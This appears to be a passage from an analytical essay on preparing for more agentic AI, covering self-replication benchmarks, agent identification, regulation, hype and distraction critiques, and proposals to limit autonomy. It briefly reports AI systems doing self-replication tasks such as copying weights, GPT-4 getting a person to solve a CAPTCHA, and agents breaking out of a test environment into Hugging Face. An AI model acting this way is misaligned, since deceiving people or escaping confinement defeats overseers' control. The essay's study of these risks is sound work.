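The original question of whether a model could replicate itself also remained useful. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which splits self-replication into 20 groups of tasks, such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's weights. In 15 of these groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts, though models still struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running. Two years after GPT-4 clearly failed at self-replication, models could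 often do many of the tasks involved, and researchers already knew what to test.

The trial took few resources, and its most valuable results were the kind Ord recommends producing early. It gave a small team experience with agents, an arrangement for testing models before release, and reasons to ask better questions. By 2026, METR was able to investigate the Hugging Face break-in within weeks. But that break-in happened during a developer's own test, and researchers had focused heavily on what agents could do and too little on how securely companies ran the tests.

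Proposals for identifying agents addressed the right problem but had little effect at first. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and co-authors proposed identifiers to show when an agent was involved in an interaction, along with activity logs and real-time monitoring. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) extended this to systems for linking an agent's actions to a responsible person and undoing harmful ones. An identifier is useful whether an agent works for a minute or a month, so rapid progress doesn't make the idea obsolete.

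Amazon and Perplexity later had a dispute over a shopping agent that didn't identify itself, which was close to what these proposals had anticipated. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signs its web requests, so websites can verify where they come from. But most of the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index have no documented practice of disclosing that they are AI. The research came early enough, but companies were slow to adopt it because websites can more easily block an agent that identifies itself.

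Chan and colleagues also made proposals of their own in 2023. The ones that helped people measure agents have fared better than the ones that would have restricted them:

| Proposal in 2023 | Situation by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Develop ways to measure agency | METR and others measure parts of it, especially the length of tasks |
| Document systems in ways that don't depend on one application | Only four of the 30 indexed agents had their own safety report |
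| Limit computing power to slow the growth of agency | California uses a computing threshold to decide which developers have safety duties, but doesn't limit training |
| Bar systems above a certain level of agency from sectors such as finance and energy | The EU's AI Act and the California and New York laws set no such level |

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious early attempt to prepare, and it shows the danger of preparing for the wrong kind of system. The draft sorted AI systems by intended use, which suits a program with one purpose but not an agent whose user may choose a new purpose with every request. Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the draft didn't cover the development of agentic systems that could be used across many sectors.

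Lawmakers corrected part of this during the negotiations by adding the duties for general-purpose models. They also allowed the European Commission to update the criteria for the riskiest models and the list of high-risk uses without a new law, the kind of flexibility Collingridge recommended. The high-risk rules still don't cover most agents, but the EU already has an office that oversees general-purpose models and a legal duty to report serious incidents, and it can build on both to adapt its rules to agents.

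## Does preparing for future agents do harm of its own?

Preparing for more agentic AI takes time and money, but some critics think it also does damage. They object that talk of powerful future agents helps the companies that sell them, draws attention away from people AI is harming now, and makes the rise of agency look unstoppable.

### Hype

Critics raised the same objection when some ethicists debated whether people should use nanotechnology to overcome their physical and mental limits. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised both supporters and opponents for treating an incredible future as real before arguing about whether it would be good. *Against nanoethics*, a Soft Machines blog post about his ideas, describes the mistake as running "if" and "then" together.

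For example, someone might say that if an AI agent could run a company alone, courts would have to decide who owes its debts. That is a sensible claim. But after enough articles about the debts, readers may assume that such agents are on their way. If a harm can only happen once a new kind of agent, A, exists, then

P(harm) = P(A) × P(harm | A)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the agent arrives within five years, and a 50% chance of harm if it does. The chance of harm is then 5%, but someone who forgets the condition will think it is 50%.

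Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses the term "criti-hype" for a related mistake, in which critics accept a seller's claims about a product and only change the tone from excitement to alarm. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the term to warnings about AI. If a company advertises an agent that can replace a whole department, a critic who warns about the lost jobs helps convince people that the agent works.

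Seth Lazar's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives an example from online advertising. Shoshana Zuboff warned that targeted adverts would turn people into marionettes, but research found that they had modest effects, if any. Lazar thinks she gave too much credit to the people selling the adverts.

He nevertheless rejects the objection, arguing that a projection of what would follow if AI had certain abilities "cannot plausibly contribute to AI hype". He adds that calling something hype doesn't refute measured progress, and that an accurate description may sound exaggerated when a technology is improving fast.

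Lazar is right about the logic, since a conditional claim doesn't imply that its condition will come true. But hype depends on what audiences come to believe, and he offers no evidence about that. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. People who read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence rated it more capable of causing such a catastrophe than people who read none. The difference was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one study and 0.25 in another. A ten-point version of the question gave a weaker result, which, after adjustment for the number of tests, could easily have been due to chance.

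So warnings can make AI seem more powerful. The experiments didn't test whether carefully conditional wording prevents this, or whether people who fear a technology become more eager to buy or invest in it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the investment boom. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they consider ChatGPT's success a simpler explanation.

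Qualifications can also get lost when people retell a result. In the 2023 trial in which GPT-4 persuaded a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a researcher had to help the model use the website. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, credits an OpenAI model with finding a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, and compares it to a screwdriver that plans and carries out its escape from a toolbox. The passage leaves out the researcher's help, which makes the model seem much more independent than it was.

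Early work can also counter hype. The same trial tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, and reported that it couldn't. Measurements of how often agents fail can counter sellers' hype about today's products. The objection is therefore much stronger against essays that assume an ability than against work that tests for it. Researchers who have to assume an ability can reduce the risk by saying how likely they think it is and by stating the assumption in the title and summary, since many people read nothing else.

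### Distraction

Nordmann also wrote that "ethical concern is a scarce resource and must not be squandered on incredible futures". On this view, researchers and legislators who spend time on future agents have less time for people whom an algorithm has wrongly accused of fraud. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a similar complaint that Vinsel made in 2024. He thinks too many academics publicly condemn the harms of technology but then study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet, instead of the technology that is causing harm now.

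In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the journal Nature made the argument about AI, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted people to focus on known problems such as misinformation, biased training data and loss of privacy.

Hoes and Gilardi tested one version of this claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants recruited through Prolific. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. They balanced each sample for political ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

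One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

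If existential headlines distract people, those who read them should give immediate harms lower ratings than the control group does. The table shows the differences between the two groups. The adjusted p-values account for the number of tests, since the researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance and, at a 5% threshold, three or four would be expected to pass by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

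| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Difference from control group | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

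Only one of the seven differences is in the direction the distraction hypothesis predicts. In the second study, the existential headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points, a difference that just misses statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The larger third study didn't reproduce this result, but it included no British participants. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a large drop among American participants is unlikely.

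Participants in the third study also thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing them. This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms.

Some people have drawn a broader conclusion from the study. The forum post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* cites it and says the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

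The published results measure separate ratings, which people can raise all at once, but a research council with a fixed budget or a parliamentary committee with limited hearings has to choose between risks. The first two studies also asked participants to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi's main analysis concentrates on the ratings. Reading five headlines once is very different from following years of news coverage. The headlines were also about catastrophe, so the results may not apply to more ordinary warnings about agents that delete files or make purchases.

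*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise concludes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs of distraction in politics and found few. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. The paper also cites an analysis by Grunewald, who found that funding for AI ethics organisations had continued and that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month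 pause in AI development in 2023, so he isn't neutral.

These examples are evidence against the claim that governments have ignored present harms. But work on present harms might have grown faster if nobody had worried about future ones. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar funders or legislatures that gave future risks different amounts of attention. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from training data may do nothing about existential risk.

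Work on future agents competes less with work on present harms when the same measure helps with both. Developers can use activity logs to find out why an agent deleted a database today, and the logs will still be useful when agents work for weeks at a time. Some harms of agency are already occurring. Chan and colleagues discuss recommender systems that learn to keep people engaged over long periods, which gives the systems an incentive to change what those people want. They also cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States.

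Distraction is a more serious concern when the work applies only to systems in the distant future and uses money that would otherwise have helped people now. A funder can limit this risk by choosing measures that are useful whether or not the forecast comes true.

### Technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops along a fixed path and determines what happens to society. Chan and colleagues describe two ways a forecast of rising agency might encourage this view. If progress seems inevitable, nobody appears responsible for it, and there seems little point in regulating or stopping it. People may also overlook the social causes of harm. For example, an agent that unfairly rejects benefit claims does so partly because a government office chose to save money and made appeals difficult.

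They reply that people can campaign against a development while preparing for it. Someone might support a ban on certain agents and also study how to limit the damage those agents would do if the ban failed.

This answers the objection that preparing means giving up. But Chan and colleagues concede that work to reduce harm could make deployment seem inevitable or more attractive, since a company can sell an agent more easily once others have made it safer. They recommend framing such work thoughtfully, which is reasonable but doesn't remove the commercial incentive.

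Some people treat agency as inevitable and conclude that they should help it along. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a forum post, considers restricting the development of agents but predicts that people will build them anyway, "because ML researchers love making things". It therefore suggests that speeding up research on agents might be better, so that influential ones arrive before the tools they could use become too powerful. *AGI isn't just a technology*, another post, calls agency seemingly inevitable, arguing that it is implausible that everyone will stop short of building fully agentic AI. Critics are therefore describing reasoning that some people use, though two forum posts don't show how common it is.

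The 2023 forecast has also had the opposite effect. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites Chan and colleagues on the urgent need to anticipate the risks of increasing agency, and argues that developers should not build the most autonomous systems.

### Proposals not to build some agents

Mitchell and colleagues, who worked at Hugging Face, sort systems by how much the AI model decides and how much people decide:

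| Level | What the model decides | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything about how it runs |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | How to use a function, including its inputs | What the functions do |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
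| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, once it has the request |

They reviewed research, products and marketing, and considered how each move up a level affects values such as privacy, safety and efficiency. Some benefits grow with autonomy, because a more autonomous agent can help with more tasks and needs less guidance, but risks to safety, security and privacy grow too. At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code may open a security hole that its developers never considered.

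"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" concludes that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and recommends semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control. One of its examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. People discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

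The difficulty is deciding what counts as fully autonomous. Coding agents already write and run new code, so the last row of the table, read literally, would rule out a large and popular class of products. Mitchell and colleagues also give a narrower definition, covering only systems that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition, a coding agent confined to a test environment would be acceptable, but only if the confinement works. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were supposed to stay inside a test environment but broke into Hugging Face.

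Restraint can also be temporary. In February 2025, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that could make purchases by themselves. Stein found that within a year the number of payment tools for agents had grown rapidly, although OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent still left the final decision at checkout to its user.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his co-authors propose an alternative to agents, a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals of its own. Researchers could use it for science and to help build more capable AI safely. Bengio and his co-authors consider it particularly dangerous to use agents to build more capable AI.

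Preventing such a system from acting like an agent takes more than removing its tools. Chan and colleagues point out that even a simple predictor may have an incentive to influence the world. A program rewarded for predicting what a user will click can improve its score by making the user's tastes more predictable.

Bengio and his co-authors therefore suggest a training objective that doesn't depend on the system's effects on the real world. They also suggest asking the system only counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody ever read its answer. Because a correct answer describes a world in which the answer has no influence, the system gains nothing by manipulating the reader. Testing whether these safeguards are enough would require a working system of comparable ability.

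### Would agents replace tools anyway?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that people wouldn't be satisfied with AI that only gives advice. In the essay, a "tool" is a system that gives a person information to act on, such as a route planner, and an "agent" is one that acts by itself.

His economic argument is that people slow the work down. If a person's part takes up a share h of the total time, and the AI's part becomes instantaneous, the whole process can speed up at most by a factor of

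1 / h

If a human overseer accounts for half of a trading program's delay, speeding up the rest can therefore never make it more than twice as fast. The pressure to remove the person also grows as the AI improves. Suppose a task takes an AI system 90 minutes and a human reviewer another ten. If the system becomes ten times faster, the whole task takes 19 minutes, and the reviewer's share of the time rises from 10% to 53%.

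People may also stop contributing much. When chess players began competing with computer assistance, strong players chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

He also argues that agents are better at learning. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think can learn more from the same resources. An agent can decline to act, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool on any task.

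Developments since 2016 only partly support Gwern's argument. The largest stage of training for language models still consists of predicting existing text, which involves no action in the world, so a system can become very capable without much agency. But developers later made large gains with reinforcement learning and by letting models use more computing power on hard questions, and both fit the argument well. His point about declining to act also overlooks one reason to prefer a tool. A buyer may want a system that can't send a payment, because that is a stronger guarantee than a system usually choosing not to.

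The economic argument depends on how much loss the reviewer prevents. If a $10 review catches a $2,000 mistake in one task out of 100, it saves $20 on average, so the company should keep the reviewer however fast the AI becomes, unless the delay costs more than the $10 net saving. It often will in high-speed trading, but a hospital or an insurer can usually wait ten minutes. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that most of the teams they interviewed had fixed the order of their agents' steps, although a freer agent would have saved more labour.

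Gwern himself writes that regulation and fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", though he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. Mitchell and colleagues' proposal would restrict companies less than Bengio's, because a company could stop short of fully autonomous agents and still sell agents that save its customers time. But a company that does this alone may lose customers to a less careful competitor, as Anthropic feared when it dropped its promise to pause. A rule binding all companies would remove that disadvantage, at least in the countries that adopt it.
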